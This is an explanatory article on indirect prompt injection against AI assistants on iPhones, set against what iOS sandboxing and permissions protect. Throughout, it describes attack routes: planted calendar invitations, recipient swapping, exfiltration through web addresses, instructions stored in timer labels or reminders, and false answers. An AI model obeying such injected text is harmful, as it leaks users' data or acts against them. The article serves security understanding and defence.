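# What iOS isolation protects when an AI assistant follows injected instructions

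## AI assistants on an iPhone and how injected instructions reach them

An AI assistant on an iPhone is software that takes requests in ordinary language and acts on them. It might find a hotel confirmation number in an old email, add an event to a calendar or draft a message to a group of friends. It is built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Some assistants, such as Anthropic's Claude, are made by outside companies, and users install them like any other app. Apple's own assistant, Siri AI, is a rebuilt version of its voice assistant and was released on 14 September 2026.

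Apple (2026) had announced Siri AI that June as an assistant that draws on a user's messages, emails and photos, answers questions about whatever is on the screen, searches the web and carries out actions across apps. It can also use content from other companies' apps once their developers connect that content to Spotlight, the iPhone's search feature. Siri AI is also more closely tied to everyday phone use than the old Siri was. *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* (Klosowski, 2026) reports that Siri and Spotlight are now one interface, so the downward swipe people used for finding an app or contact now invokes the assistant as well.

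Strangers write much of the text that an AI assistant on an iPhone processes. Anyone can send the user an email or a calendar invitation, or publish a web page. If that text contains instructions, the assistant may follow them.

### The loop

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a calendar or send a message by itself. To let it act, developers run it in a loop. The surrounding software first combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any extra content that might help, such as the week's appointments, into a single prompt. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, which is a request that the software run a named function with arguments the model generated. The software runs the function, adds the result to the prompt and sends the updated prompt back to the model. The loop repeats until the model returns an answer for the user.

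Apple's *Secure your app*, a talk for developers at the company's June 2026 conference, explains the loop using Loose Leaf, an imaginary social network for tea drinkers. The app's new feature organizes tea parties. It checks the user's calendar for a free afternoon, uses friends' profiles to decide whom to invite and what to serve, and orders the tea. For each tool, the developer supplies a name, a description, a list of arguments and the code to run. The model receives the description and the list of arguments, and uses them to choose which tool to call and what values to pass.

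Apple's keynote at the same conference included a more elaborate example. A presenter asked Siri for the football World Cup schedule and then for help planning a party around one match. According to Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*, Siri fetched the schedule from the internet, suggested dishes from the two countries, searched the presenter's message history and found a mention of coconut cookies, then drafted an invitation with the menu and prepared to send it to a group chat. After the presenter's two requests, material from the web and old messages shaped everything Siri did.

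### Instructions in other people's text

Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in content a model processes, such as an email or a web page, to redirect what the model does. In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake, Endres and colleagues described this attack when most people assumed that anyone trying to subvert a model would type to it directly. They showed that an attacker with no access to the conversation could plant text where an application was likely to retrieve it. They demonstrated the attack on Bing's chat feature, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and on their own test applications.

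In the Loose Leaf version, a user asks for help with a tea party and the app attaches the calendar to the request. One event in the calendar contains an instruction to delete the user's data. The attacker could plant it by sending an invitation, without a password or a flaw in the app's code. Apple therefore tells developers to treat the whole calendar as untrusted, along with the feed of friends' posts. Untrusted content here means any text or image reaching the model that someone other than the user or developer *could* have written, so the calendar counts even though the user wrote most of its entries. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists desktop notifications beside emails, calendar events and web pages, and notes that images, video and audio can hold instructions too.

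People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, where a user coaxes a model into producing something its maker forbids. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection, because an embarrassing answer looks like the model vendor's problem. With indirect injection, however, the user is the victim, and the developer's own app may have handed over the private data.

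### Why the model cannot reliably tell the difference

Developers try to prevent injected instructions from working by telling the model which parts of the prompt are commands and which are material to work on. This helps somewhat, but the model receives these labels in the same stream of text as the material itself.

Programmers solved a similar problem in older software. Many websites once built database commands by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, the standard database language, and a visitor who typed a fragment of SQL into a form could make the database run it. Parameterized queries prevent this by fixing the structure of the command before the input goes in, so the database can never interpret the input as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why the same fix does not work for language models. A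 parser can use SQL's grammar to keep code and data apart, but English has no grammatical marker for "this sentence is only data", and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they occur.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it encourages people to wait for a similar fix. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far. Developers can train it to give priority to their instructions, or mark untrusted passages, but the underlying mechanism still doesn't distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted text. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated and that designers should plan for what happens when it succeeds.

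There is now a formal argument for something close to this. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the fact that a model converts every token into a vector, a list of numbers, using the same conversion whoever wrote the token. Suppose an ideal observer sees one of the model's internal representations and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, each being equally likely beforehand. The lowest achievable error rate is

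P = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It is 0 when their distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.98, the best possible observer still errs once in a hundred guesses. Only complete separation brings the error to zero.

Complete separation is impossible for the raw vectors, because "write" or "you" gets the same vector in a developer's instructions as in a stranger's email. Deeper in the model, where context has changed each representation, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap rather than prove it. The second part of their proof is that the same content can be encoded in endlessly many ways, for instance with look-alike characters or added meaningless strings, and no finite amount of training can guarantee that a model will treat them all alike. A model that ignores a plainly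 worded injection might therefore obey the same injection in another form.

The theorem rules out a guarantee against prompt injection, which is a narrower claim than "prompt injection is unsolvable". It does not measure how often attacks succeed against any particular model, and it does not apply to systems in which a mechanism outside the model decides whether a tool may run. This exception matters a great deal on a phone, where the operating system already controls programs' access to the user's data.

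### What an injection can change

Apple distinguishes two ways an injection can affect an assistant's actions. In data poisoning, the attacker influences the arguments of an action. For example, a user asks the assistant to message their mother, and an injected instruction changes the recipient to the attacker. In action poisoning, the attacker influences which action runs. For example, a user asks for a summary of an email, and the model instead opens a web address the attacker chose, with the email's text appended, so that loading the page sends the text to the attacker.

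Data poisoning is arguably the harder of the two to notice. The user did ask to send a message, so a safeguard that checks only the type of action will not detect a problem.

Some actions that look harmless can still help an attacker. Loose Leaf has a tool that sets a brewing timer, which can have a text label. An injection can make the model write new instructions into that label. When the user later asks what timers are running, the assistant includes the label in a new prompt, so the instructions reach the model even if the original email or post is not in that prompt.

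### The lethal trifecta

Whether injected instructions cause serious harm depends on what else the assistant can do. Willison's rule of thumb, the "lethal trifecta", is that an attacker can steal a user's data when one system combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. A tool that loads an image from a web address is enough to send data out, as is a link that the user taps, because the address itself can contain the stolen text.

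Willison lists products in which researchers had found such attacks, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025, including Anthropic's Claude app for iOS in December 2024. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which data left. This is fair evidence that the rule is useful, but the usual fix left the model as easy to mislead as before.

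Blocking outward communication protects against data theft, but not against an assistant that deletes photos or spends money. Apple therefore extends the third element from outward communication to any action with side effects. In Loose Leaf, ordering tea puts money at risk, posting to the public feed could leak private information, and deleting a photo may be irreversible. Apple's version suits a phone better, because phone apps make payments and control door locks. But this broader element is also much harder to remove, since an assistant that can't take actions with side effects can do little more than answer questions.

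People were worried about this combination well before Siri AI shipped. In March 2025 Apple postponed the "more personalized" Siri it had promised, saying only that the work would take longer than it had thought. Willison, writing from outside the company in *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features*, offered "a hunch" that the delay might relate to security, because the promised features would let Siri read information in apps and act on it while the same model also processed emails and texts from strangers. The risk is real whether or not it caused the delay, and Apple's engineers were explaining it to developers fifteen months later.

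### Three ways to put an assistant on a phone

The loop is the same everywhere, but on an iPhone it comes in three arrangements, which differ in where the model runs and whose code carries out the action.

The first is the third-party assistant app, such as Claude. Anthropic's *Use Claude with iOS apps* describes an assistant that can read and edit a calendar, manage reminders, look up the user's location and, for some subscribers in the United States, analyze health records. The model runs on servers, and when it calls one of these tools, Anthropic's code in the app carries out the request through interfaces Apple provides. Reminders, for example, go through Apple's Reminders framework and its permission prompts, as MacStories found when trying the feature. Such assistants may also have connectors, which link the company's servers to a user's online accounts, such as email or cloud storage.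 An action taken through a connector runs on servers and need not involve data on the phone.

The second arrangement is an ordinary app with a model built in, like Loose Leaf. Developers can build one with the Foundation Models framework, Apple's programming interface for language models. The model no longer has to run on the phone or be Apple's. Apple's *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026) describes new access to Apple's servers and to third-party and open-source models, and MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Major AI and Developer Tool Updates* (2026) lists Claude and Gemini among the models an app can now call through the framework. Wherever the model runs, the app's code executes the tool. The developer who wrote the tea-ordering function also decides what, if anything, must happen before it runs.

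Siri AI is the third, and it splits the work between companies. Apple supplies the model and the system orchestrator, the software that coordinates it. The index of the user's content and the catalog of available actions stay on the device. The models run partly on the device and partly on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system of servers for requests that a phone cannot handle. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the most demanding tasks, including agentic tool use, now go to an extension of that system on NVIDIA processors in Google's data centers. The actions often belong to third-party apps. A developer writes an App Intent, an action that Siri and other system features can run, and fits it to an app schema, Apple's standard definition for actions of that type. Siri's model can then choose the action, such as deleting a photo from Loose Leaf, and the app's code performs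 it if Apple's checks allow it.

Running the model in a more private location gives limited protection against injected instructions. Private Cloud Compute is designed to stop Apple, Google or an intruder in the data center from seeing a user's request, and Apple promises that its servers keep no data afterwards. A malicious invitation arrives as part of the request, so these protections do not block it, and a model on the phone will process it just as a model in a data center would. The arrangements differ in which tools the model can use and what checks apply to their use.

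David C suggests that designers judge the danger by assuming the attacker can directly use every tool the model can call. That may be too pessimistic on an iPhone, because iOS confines each app to a sandbox and asks the user before releasing certain kinds of data. But Apple built the sandbox to contain apps, and a misled assistant is an app, or a part of iOS, with intact code and access the user granted. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy. Once the model is following a stranger's instructions, what still limits the data it can read and the actions it can take?

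## What the iOS sandbox and permission prompts enforce

The most basic limit is the sandbox, which confines an app to its own files and the services iOS offers it. iOS also uses permission prompts, system dialogs in which the user can grant an app access to data such as calendars or health records. Both apply to third-party assistants and to ordinary apps with a built-in model. Siri AI is part of iOS and works under different rules.

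### Confinement to a home directory

When a user installs an app, iOS creates a home directory for it at a random location. Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS* explains that the app can't open other apps' files and can get outside information only through services iOS explicitly provides. For example, an app that needs a contact's phone number must request it through Apple's contacts interface, because it can't open the contacts database directly. iOS then checks whether the app is allowed to have the number.

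Other restrictions stop an app from getting around the sandbox. Third-party apps run under a user account called "mobile", which has no administrative rights. The storage partition that holds the operating system is read-only. iOS leaves out tools such as remote login, and its programming interfaces don't let an app raise its own privileges to modify other apps or the system. An app can work in the background only through interfaces Apple provides, so it can't keep itself running freely after the user leaves it.

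Some capabilities, such as iCloud, also require an entitlement, which is a right signed into the app. Because the app's digital signature covers its entitlements, nobody can add or change one after signing. According to 8kSec, a security training firm, every App Store app runs under the same sandbox rules, and apps start out with different powers because their entitlements differ. Apple's *Protecting app access to user data* describes another layer, Data Vault, which since iOS 13.4 has helped protect third-party apps' data even from processes that don't run in a sandbox.

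The iOS sandbox restricts an app with a language model in the same way as any other app. If a malicious invitation contains instructions to find the user's bank statements, an assistant that follows them still can't open the banking app's files.

### What the prompts guard

For most of the personal data available through iOS services, the user decides which apps get access. Apple's *App privacy access settings* lists the categories, which include calendars, contacts, photos, reminders, health data, location and home accessories, as well as hardware such as the camera and microphone. An app also needs permission to paste something the user copied from another app, according to Apple's overview of privacy controls.

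The first time an app tries to use one of these, iOS shows a prompt with a short explanation from the developer. That explanation ships with the app, so injected instructions can't reword it. iOS then remembers the user's answer. Apple's *TN3179*, a technical note about access to devices on the user's own network, describes how that permission works. It starts as "undetermined", and the user's answer to the prompt changes it to "allowed" or "denied". Later attempts follow that answer without another prompt, unless the user changes the setting.

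An assistant may hold a permission for years. Suppose a user allows calendar access while adding a dentist's appointment. Two years later, instructions in a stranger's invitation lead the assistant to search the whole calendar, and iOS allows it under the original permission.

In a couple of cases the user makes fewer decisions than this. Apps get access to iCloud Drive by default once the user signs in to iCloud, and the user has to turn it off for each app. For employer-supervised devices, Apple's *WWDC26 app management updates* (2026) previewed a single iOS 27 prompt that covers several permissions, including camera, microphone and location. The employer chooses the settings in advance, and Allow is the default button.

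### Partial grants

iOS lets users grant apps partial access to several kinds of data. Since iOS 14, a user can share selected photos instead of the whole library, an option that Apple's *Meet the new Photos picker* introduced to developers. iOS 18 added a similar option for contacts. Apple's *Meet the Contact Access Button* (2024) describes two dialogs. In the first, the user chooses whether to share contacts at all, and in the second, whether to share all of them or only selected ones. Users can also share only an approximate location, to within an area of about ten square miles.

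Limited access helps protect against a misled assistant because an app can't leak data it can't read. If the user shared six contacts to plan a party, an injection can expose only those six through the contacts interface. It may still damage them, since an app with limited access can modify the contacts it sees.

For calendar access, a user can choose None, Add Events Only or Full Access. MacRumors notes that full access includes each event's location, invitees, attachments and notes. Apple's *Accessing the event store* explains that an app with write-only access, the Add Events Only option, can create events but can't read any, including the ones it created. If it requests a list of calendars, it gets a single empty virtual calendar. With this setting, the assistant can't leak the user's appointments, and a stranger's invitation can't reach the model through the calendar.

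An assistant with write-only access to the calendar can't answer "When am I free on Thursday?", and Apple offers no read-only access. Reading events requires full access, which also lets the app edit and delete them. For reminders, Apple offers only full access. As a sensible precaution, a developer can give the model a tool that reads events and none that deletes them, but iOS doesn't require this.

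iOS 27 adds a choice for health data, according to *iOS 27 Health permissions*, a developer's post on Apple's forum. Users can share the past 30 days or everything on record, and both options include all future data. The developer calls the privacy gain thin, because the narrower grant keeps growing for as long as the user keeps the app.

### Pickers and compose sheets

Apple provides system interfaces that let an app handle single items without standing permission. The photos picker looks like part of the app but runs in a separate process. The app can't access the picker directly or screenshot it, and receives only the photos the user selects. A similar picker for contacts returns a one-time copy of the chosen entries. The system's calendar event editor also runs outside the app and can display all of the user's calendars without giving the app access to them.

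The Contact Access Button is harder to secure because it sits inside the app's own screen and can share a contact with one tap. A malicious app might disguise the button or fake the tap. Apple therefore made the button respond only to "validated events", presumably real touches rather than ones generated by code. The button also grants no access if its text has too little contrast or if something covers part of it. A model following injected instructions can't meet those conditions with a tool call.

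An iOS app can use Apple's *MFMessageComposeViewController* to show a compose sheet with a text message's recipients and text filled in. The user can edit, cancel or send the message, and if the user chooses to send it, the Messages app does so. Apple provides an equivalent sheet for email. An assistant that has only these sheets can draft a message to an attacker but can't send it without the user.

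I would not treat the two designs as equally strong.

The user chooses the photos in the photos picker, so an attacker has nothing to alter beforehand, but iOS doesn't control what an app does with a photo once it has it. The compose sheet, however, is filled in by the model and then approved by the user. If an injection has swapped the recipient, the only sign may be an unfamiliar number in the "To" field, and the attack works if the user taps Send anyway.

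### No prompt for the internet

To steal data, an attacker also needs a way to get it off the phone. Apple's documentation doesn't describe any permission an app needs to contact an arbitrary internet server.

Apple's list of privacy settings has no entry for internet access. The closest thing is the permission prompt for the local network, which covers devices such as printers and televisions on the same Wi-Fi. Apple's *If an app would like to connect to devices on your local network* tells users that an app can still use the internet after they tap Don't Allow. Apple's *Support local network privacy in your app* tells developers that they needn't do anything if their app only uses "the wide internet". According to the technical note, whether an app needs permission depends on the address. Connecting to a device on the local network requires permission, while looking up an ordinary internet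 name does not.

The local restriction doesn't apply to traffic from Safari or from a web view, the component that displays web pages inside an app. An assistant that uses a web view to open an address supplied by the model could therefore, in principle, contact a device in the user's home without triggering the prompt.

Full calendar access gives an assistant two parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, private data and untrusted content. The third part, a way to send data out, requires no iOS permission. Calendar access can therefore be the only iOS permission a user has to grant for an assistant to have all three.

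The app's own code may still prevent exfiltration, though iOS leaves this to the developer. An app can contact any server, but its model can only make the tool calls the developer has provided. If no tool accepts a web address, and the app doesn't load images or display links from the model's output, the model has no obvious way to send data to an attacker.

When the model runs on a company's servers, the app normally sends private data off the phone as part of the prompt, and iOS can't control where those servers send it. Users can turn on the App Privacy Report, which shows how apps use their permissions and which domains they contact. Apple's *Control access to information in apps on iPhone* explains where to find it. The report can show an unfamiliar domain after an app has contacted it. But if the assistant company's server contacts the attacker's site, the report will look normal because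 the phone has connected only to the assistant company.

### The confused deputy

Apple built most of these defenses to contain hostile or hijacked code. Apple (2026) writes in its January security guide that the protections in its chips limit the damage "even if attacker code somehow executes". Apple's *Operating system integrity* describes features that protect running trusted code against attacks from malicious apps, the web or elsewhere.

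Execute Never, one of those features, shows why prompt injection gets past them. It marks areas of memory as data so that the processor won't run their contents as instructions. Language models lack this separation. The processor still treats a malicious email as data, even while the model follows the instructions in it. The attacker hasn't corrupted any memory or added any code, and the app's signature is still valid.

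Operating-system designers have known about a related failure for decades. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, was in a directory called SYSX. The operators let the compiler write files in that directory so it could record statistics on how people used the programming language. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in SYSX too. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had the right to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

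The operating system had enforced its rule correctly, and the compiler's code had been correct until the operators gave it the extra right. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having "authority stemming from two sources", the user who ran it and its own license to write in SYSX. The compiler had no way to specify which authority to use for a particular file.

An assistant on an iPhone can fail in much the same way. Take an app with full calendar access and a tool that loads web pages:

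1. The user asks what is happening on Thursday. The app requests Thursday's events, and iOS confirms that the app has calendar access.
2. The notes of one event, which a stranger sent as an invitation, contain instructions to collect the whole month's events and append them to a web address.
3. The model calls the calendar tool again with different dates. The app makes the same kind of request as before, and iOS finds the same app with the same permission.
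4. The model calls the web tool with the attacker's address. iOS requires no permission for this, and the data leaves the phone.

Every check in this example correctly determines whether the app may read the calendar, as Apple designed it to, but none compares the request with what the user asked for. iOS grants permissions to an app as a whole, and Apple's engineers tell developers that a permission also covers any outside code they build into the app. By the same rule, a language model inside the app has the app's permissions, whoever wrote the text it is following.

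iOS has never protected data from an app that the user has allowed to access it. Any app with calendar access, for example, could always send the calendar to a stranger, so users relied on the developer's honesty and competence. With an AI assistant, an honest developer isn't enough, because anyone who can send the user an invitation may influence what the app does with the calendar.

The assistant's position is also worse than the compiler's in one respect, because someone who controls a model's output can choose which tool runs, what arguments it gets and what happens next. The user of Tymshare's compiler could choose only where the debugging output went.

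Hardy explains that having the compiler reject forbidden file names wouldn't have worked, because SYSX held other sensitive files and some requests to write there might be legitimate. Tymshare gave the compiler a way to declare which authority it was using, but soon found that some programs needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

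The photos picker comes close to a capability, since the user's selection both identifies a photo and authorizes its release. Calendar access is a standing permission, much closer to the compiler's license in the original confused deputy example. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control and capability systems are fundamentally different, which suggests that dividing permissions more finely won't turn access control into a capability system. Replacing standing permissions with pickers would be safer, but it would make an assistant much less useful, because opening the calendar would be quicker than selecting every event for the assistant to read.

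### What a misled app still cannot do

The confused deputy argument applies only to authority the app already has. A misled assistant can't read another app's files, however persuasive the injected text. It also can't modify the operating system or other apps, so an attacker can't use it to install anything that remains after the user deletes the assistant. If the app lacks a permission, the injection may trigger a prompt, but the user still has to answer it.

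A third-party iOS app also can't operate another app by tapping its buttons and reading the results on its screen. By contrast, Apple describes Mac permissions that let an app control other apps, and another, Full Disk Access, that opens data from Mail, Messages and Safari as well as backups. Apple lists screen recording and input monitoring among the guarded categories for macOS but not for iOS. Its iOS list also has no permission for reading the user's Messages history or Mail's mailboxes. A third-party assistant may still reach the same email through a connector, which bypasses the phone's permissions.

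These limits hold even if the attacker controls every word the model produces. David C's advice to assume that an attacker can use all of the model's tools is still sound on an iPhone, but the sandbox restricts what any tool running on the phone can do. The user can also see and withdraw most of the relevant permissions in Settings. All this depends on iOS enforcing its own boundaries, which bugs have sometimes allowed apps to cross.

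The damage an attacker can still do varies greatly with the permissions each user grants. If a user only lets the assistant add calendar events and picks photos one at a time, an attacker can reach little on the phone. With full access to calendars, contacts, photos and health data, one app can read all of it, and the sandbox doesn't separate one kind of data from another inside that app. The app also needs no permission to read its own home directory, which may hold past conversations and documents the user has shared, including material from apps the assistant could never have accessed itself.

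## What third-party assistant apps can reach

Anthropic documents each of Claude's iPhone tools in enough detail to show which of these limits applies to it. Claude can read four kinds of private data, each with the user's permission: calendar, reminders, current location and, for paying subscribers in the United States, Apple Health. Besides step counts, the health data includes heart rate, blood pressure, weight, sleep stages and, for users who record it, what they eat.

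Claude can also create, edit and delete calendar events and reminders, although whether it can edit an event depends on who owns the event. It can't create a new reminder list or write to Apple Health.

For texts and emails, Claude only writes a draft, which appears as a card in the conversation. When the user taps the card, Messages or Mail opens with the text filled in, and the user sends it from there. Other apps such as WhatsApp and Gmail work too. Claude needs no permission for this because it passes the draft through iOS's sharing system. New calendar events can go through Apple's event editor in a similar way, so Claude can prepare an appointment even if the user has refused calendar access.

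Claude has no direct access to contacts and doesn't read existing texts or emails on the phone. Anthropic could add a contacts tool in any update, but iOS doesn't allow it to add access to those texts and emails.

Anthropic also promises that Claude "only accesses the data necessary for each specific request". This fairly describes an assistant that is working properly, but it doesn't limit one that has been misled. The model determines which data a request needs, so an injection that changes its understanding of the task also changes which data seems necessary.

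### Allow once or always

When Claude tries to use a tool such as the calendar, the user can choose "Allow once", "Always allow" or "Don't allow". These options presumably come from the Claude app's code, since Apple's calendar setting offers different ones. MacStories' *Testing Claude's Native Integration with Reminders and Calendar on iOS and iPadOS* describes a Permissions page in the app where the user can turn on read or write access for each tool and choose whether it runs automatically or needs approval every time.

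iOS asks the user for calendar access only once. Setting Claude to ask every time adds a check on each calendar lookup, which the user gives up by choosing "Always allow". Claude also keeps its tool use in the conversation history, so the results of a lookup stay there after the approval no longer applies.

Untrusted text can reach Claude without any of these tools. Anthropic's *Use Claude app intents, shortcuts, and widgets on iOS* explains how to select text in another app and send it to Claude from the Share menu, and how to start a photo analysis from the Lock Screen without unlocking the phone. Users can also build Claude into a shortcut, an automation that passes results from one app to the next. A shortcut that asks Claude to summarize a web page and then texts the summary to a colleague could send words the user has never read, depending on how the user sets it up.

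### How Claude's reach grew

An earlier version of the help page, Anthropic's *Using Claude with iOS Apps*, describes a much narrower product. In the phone's apps, Claude could only draft texts, emails and calendar events. It didn't read existing events, and Anthropic told users that no personal data from their apps went to Claude. A stranger's invitation therefore couldn't reach the model through the phone's calendar, and an injection from elsewhere couldn't make Claude read the calendar.

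By about September 2025, the Claude app could create reminders. MacStories asked Claude to find a writer's annual iOS reviews and create a reminder for each, 15 minutes apart, with the link in the notes. Claude searched the web, requested access to Reminders and created the entries as instructed. It also listed its reminder tools, including one that deletes reminders.

The test was harmless, but it gave the assistant web pages written by other people and write access to the user's reminders in the same conversation. Injected text can therefore reach a later prompt through a reminder, as it could through Loose Leaf's timer label.

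None of this needed a change to iOS. MacStories had made a similar observation about Perplexity, an AI search company whose voice assistant came to the iPhone a few months before Claude's new tools. Perplexity had used interfaces open to any developer, not a loophole, and nothing prevented it from adding the clipboard or the photo library next. The sandbox limits what an assistant can reach, and the developer's updates determine how much of that the assistant uses. iOS requires the user's permission before an app gets a new category of data, but not when the developer gives the model a new tool for data the app can already access. A calendar assistant can therefore gain the ability to delete events without a new permission prompt.

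### ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini

ChatGPT reads Apple Health under the same rules as Claude. iDrop News' *OpenAI Beats Apple to the Punch with ‘ChatGPT Health’* points out that Apple's partnership with OpenAI does not exempt the app, and that users can choose to share only their heart rate, for example. Apple Health is only one of ChatGPT's sources of health data. iGeeksBlog lists medications, lab results and recent doctor's visits among the data ChatGPT can use, some of it from linked medical records. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* explains that users link those records by signing in with their healthcare provider. The iPhone's health permission therefore covers only part of the health data ChatGPT may have.

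ChatGPT users can also connect their contacts. According to OpenAI's European privacy policy, the purpose is to identify which contacts use its services. That is very different from letting the model look people up, but the same iOS permission would cover both uses.

Perplexity's assistant could take more actions when it launched in April 2025. According to MacRumors' *Perplexity's New iOS Voice Assistant Works Where Siri Still Can't*, it could, with the necessary permissions, send emails and messages, make calls, edit calendar events, book Ubers and make restaurant-style reservations through booking sites. But MacStories found that it used Mail's compose sheet for email, so the user still had to tap Send.

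Google's Gemini can read Gmail and Google Calendar through the user's Google account, so its access is more like ChatGPT's linked accounts than Claude's phone tools.

| Assistant and route | Data it can read | Actions | Check before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, phone tools | Calendar, reminders, location, some health data | Creates, edits and deletes events and reminders | iOS permission, then Claude's own setting (automatic or ask each time) |
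| Claude, drafts | No existing texts or emails | Prepares texts and emails | User sends from another app |
| ChatGPT, Apple Health | Health categories the user selects | Answers questions about them | Apple's health permission screen |
| ChatGPT, linked accounts | Email, calendars, files and other account data | Can send, edit, delete or buy, depending on the account | OpenAI's permission level and approval cards |
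| Perplexity, voice assistant at launch | Calendar and reminders | Edits events, sets reminders, plays music, prepares emails | iOS permissions; compose sheet for email |

### A planted invitation, worked through

Suppose a user has given Claude full calendar access and chosen "Always allow". They have also shared their location and reminders but haven't linked any online accounts. A stranger sends them a calendar invitation with instructions in its notes. When the user asks about the week ahead, Claude reads the events, which puts the notes in its prompt.

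The analysis below is inferred from Anthropic's and Apple's documentation and has not been tested in an attack. It assumes that the model obeys the injected instructions. The model may well not obey them, but the assumption is realistic because researchers have misled Google's Gemini with planted calendar invitations.

| What the attacker wants | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Files from the user's banking app | The sandbox |
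| Existing texts and emails on the phone | The sandbox, and iOS has no permission that would open them |
| The user's contacts | Claude has no contacts tool, and iOS would require a permission |
| Health data the user hasn't shared | The iOS health permission |
| Events from the rest of the year | Nothing |
| The user's current location | Nothing, if Claude's location tool also runs automatically |
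| A text or email to the attacker | The compose sheet, if the user notices and doesn't tap Send |
| Deleted events or reminders | Nothing in iOS; Claude's write setting, if it asks each time |
| A web request that carries data out | Nothing in iOS; Anthropic's limits on the model's web tools |
| A false answer about the week | Nothing |

The iOS sandbox still confines third-party assistant apps, but the other protections are much more uneven. The calendar is the least protected, because a question about it only makes sense if the user has given the app access to it.

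It is harder to tell whether events from the rest of the year could reach the attacker. None of Claude's phone tools can send a message without the user. But Claude can also search the web, and it runs on Anthropic's servers, where the events already are by this point. If the model can open an address the attacker chooses, it can send the events out that way. Willison's list includes a December 2024 attack on Claude's iOS app, so the concern is more than theoretical, although that attack was on an older version.

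An attacker may not need to extract any data. The injected text could make Claude tell the user that Thursday's meeting has moved to a different address, or that the dentist wants a call back on a new number. Giving this false information requires no tool call, so no permission or confirmation applies. If the model also creates a reminder to call the number, the false number is saved in Apple's Reminders app, where the user has little reason to connect it with a stranger's invitation.

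Setting Claude to ask before every calendar lookup helps somewhat, because an attempt to read the rest of the year then produces a second request. But that request arrives moments after the user asked about their calendar, so it looks like part of the same task. Making Claude ask before it writes to the calendar seems more useful, because a request to delete an event is out of place when the user only wanted to know what was on.

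### Accounts the phone never sees

If the same user links an email account to Claude through a connector, Anthropic's servers can get messages directly from the email provider, so the sandbox no longer protects those messages. The user may not notice whether Claude is getting data from the phone or from a linked account. When MacStories asked about upcoming events, Claude kept checking a linked Google Calendar until the tester told it to use the iPhone's calendar.

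With a connector, the assistant's maker and the account provider control access. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* sets out four levels:

- **Always ask:** ChatGPT asks before it reads from the account or changes anything.
- **Allow read actions:** it reads freely and asks before making changes.
- **Allow low-risk actions:** it also makes changes that OpenAI classes as low-risk. Riskier ones may need confirmation, or ChatGPT may refuse them.
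- **Allow all actions:** it carries out any supported action without asking.

OpenAI doesn't offer the last level in its standard account-wide selector, though it may appear for an individual account. Below that level, ChatGPT may show an approval card that names the app and the proposed action. Depending on the account, the card can include an "Always allow" button, so a user can switch from case-by-case to standing approval in the middle of a task.

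Choosing "Allow read actions" guards against destructive attacks but leaves a lot open to theft, because a mailbox alone supplies two parts of the lethal trifecta: private data and untrusted content. Protection then depends on stopping the data from leaving. OpenAI lists sending an email, changing sharing settings, making a purchase and sharing sensitive personal information among the actions that may need extra review, which covers many of an attacker's obvious moves. It doesn't explain whether a fixed rule or another model decides how risky an action is. This matters because a malicious email might mislead a model but wouldn't change a fixed rule.

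The limits also have gaps that a user could easily miss. In workplace accounts, blocking an app's direct actions doesn't necessarily stop ChatGPT from retrieving data it has already synced. Lowering the permission level doesn't disconnect the account, so the user has to disconnect it separately.

Agents extend this arrangement from answering questions to carrying out whole tasks. ChatGPT's agent mode has a browser, a terminal for running commands and access to linked accounts. OpenAI says tasks usually take 5 to 30 minutes and that the agent pauses for confirmation "when needed". It advises users to enable only the apps a task requires and to avoid sensitive logins and open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything." This is good advice because it limits what the agent can reach before any injection arrives. OpenAI also suggests stopping a task if something looks suspicious,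 but that is less reassuring when the task may run for half an hour while the user does something else.

OpenAI's business product has a firmer default. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* states that agents need human approval to write data unless the person who built the agent changes the setting. An employee using a colleague's agent therefore relies on the colleague's choice.

OpenAI's newest consumer agents, Dots, act without waiting for a request. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, and that on 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Muse is Meta's competing agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT* help pages cover when Dots need the user's approval and how to review and approve purchases made with a card saved in ChatGPT Wallet.

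In the calendar example, the user had at least asked a question and was looking at the screen when the answer came back. An agent that checks email unprompted can read injected instructions while the user isn't looking at the phone, and the user then has less context for judging any approval request. If an iPhone owner uses such an agent, iOS protects the data that exists only on the phone, and the agent's maker has to protect the rest.

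### Apple's rules for agent apps

Apple could restrict agents through App Store review as well as through iOS. It has not yet published a rule specifically for agents, but several general rules apply to them.

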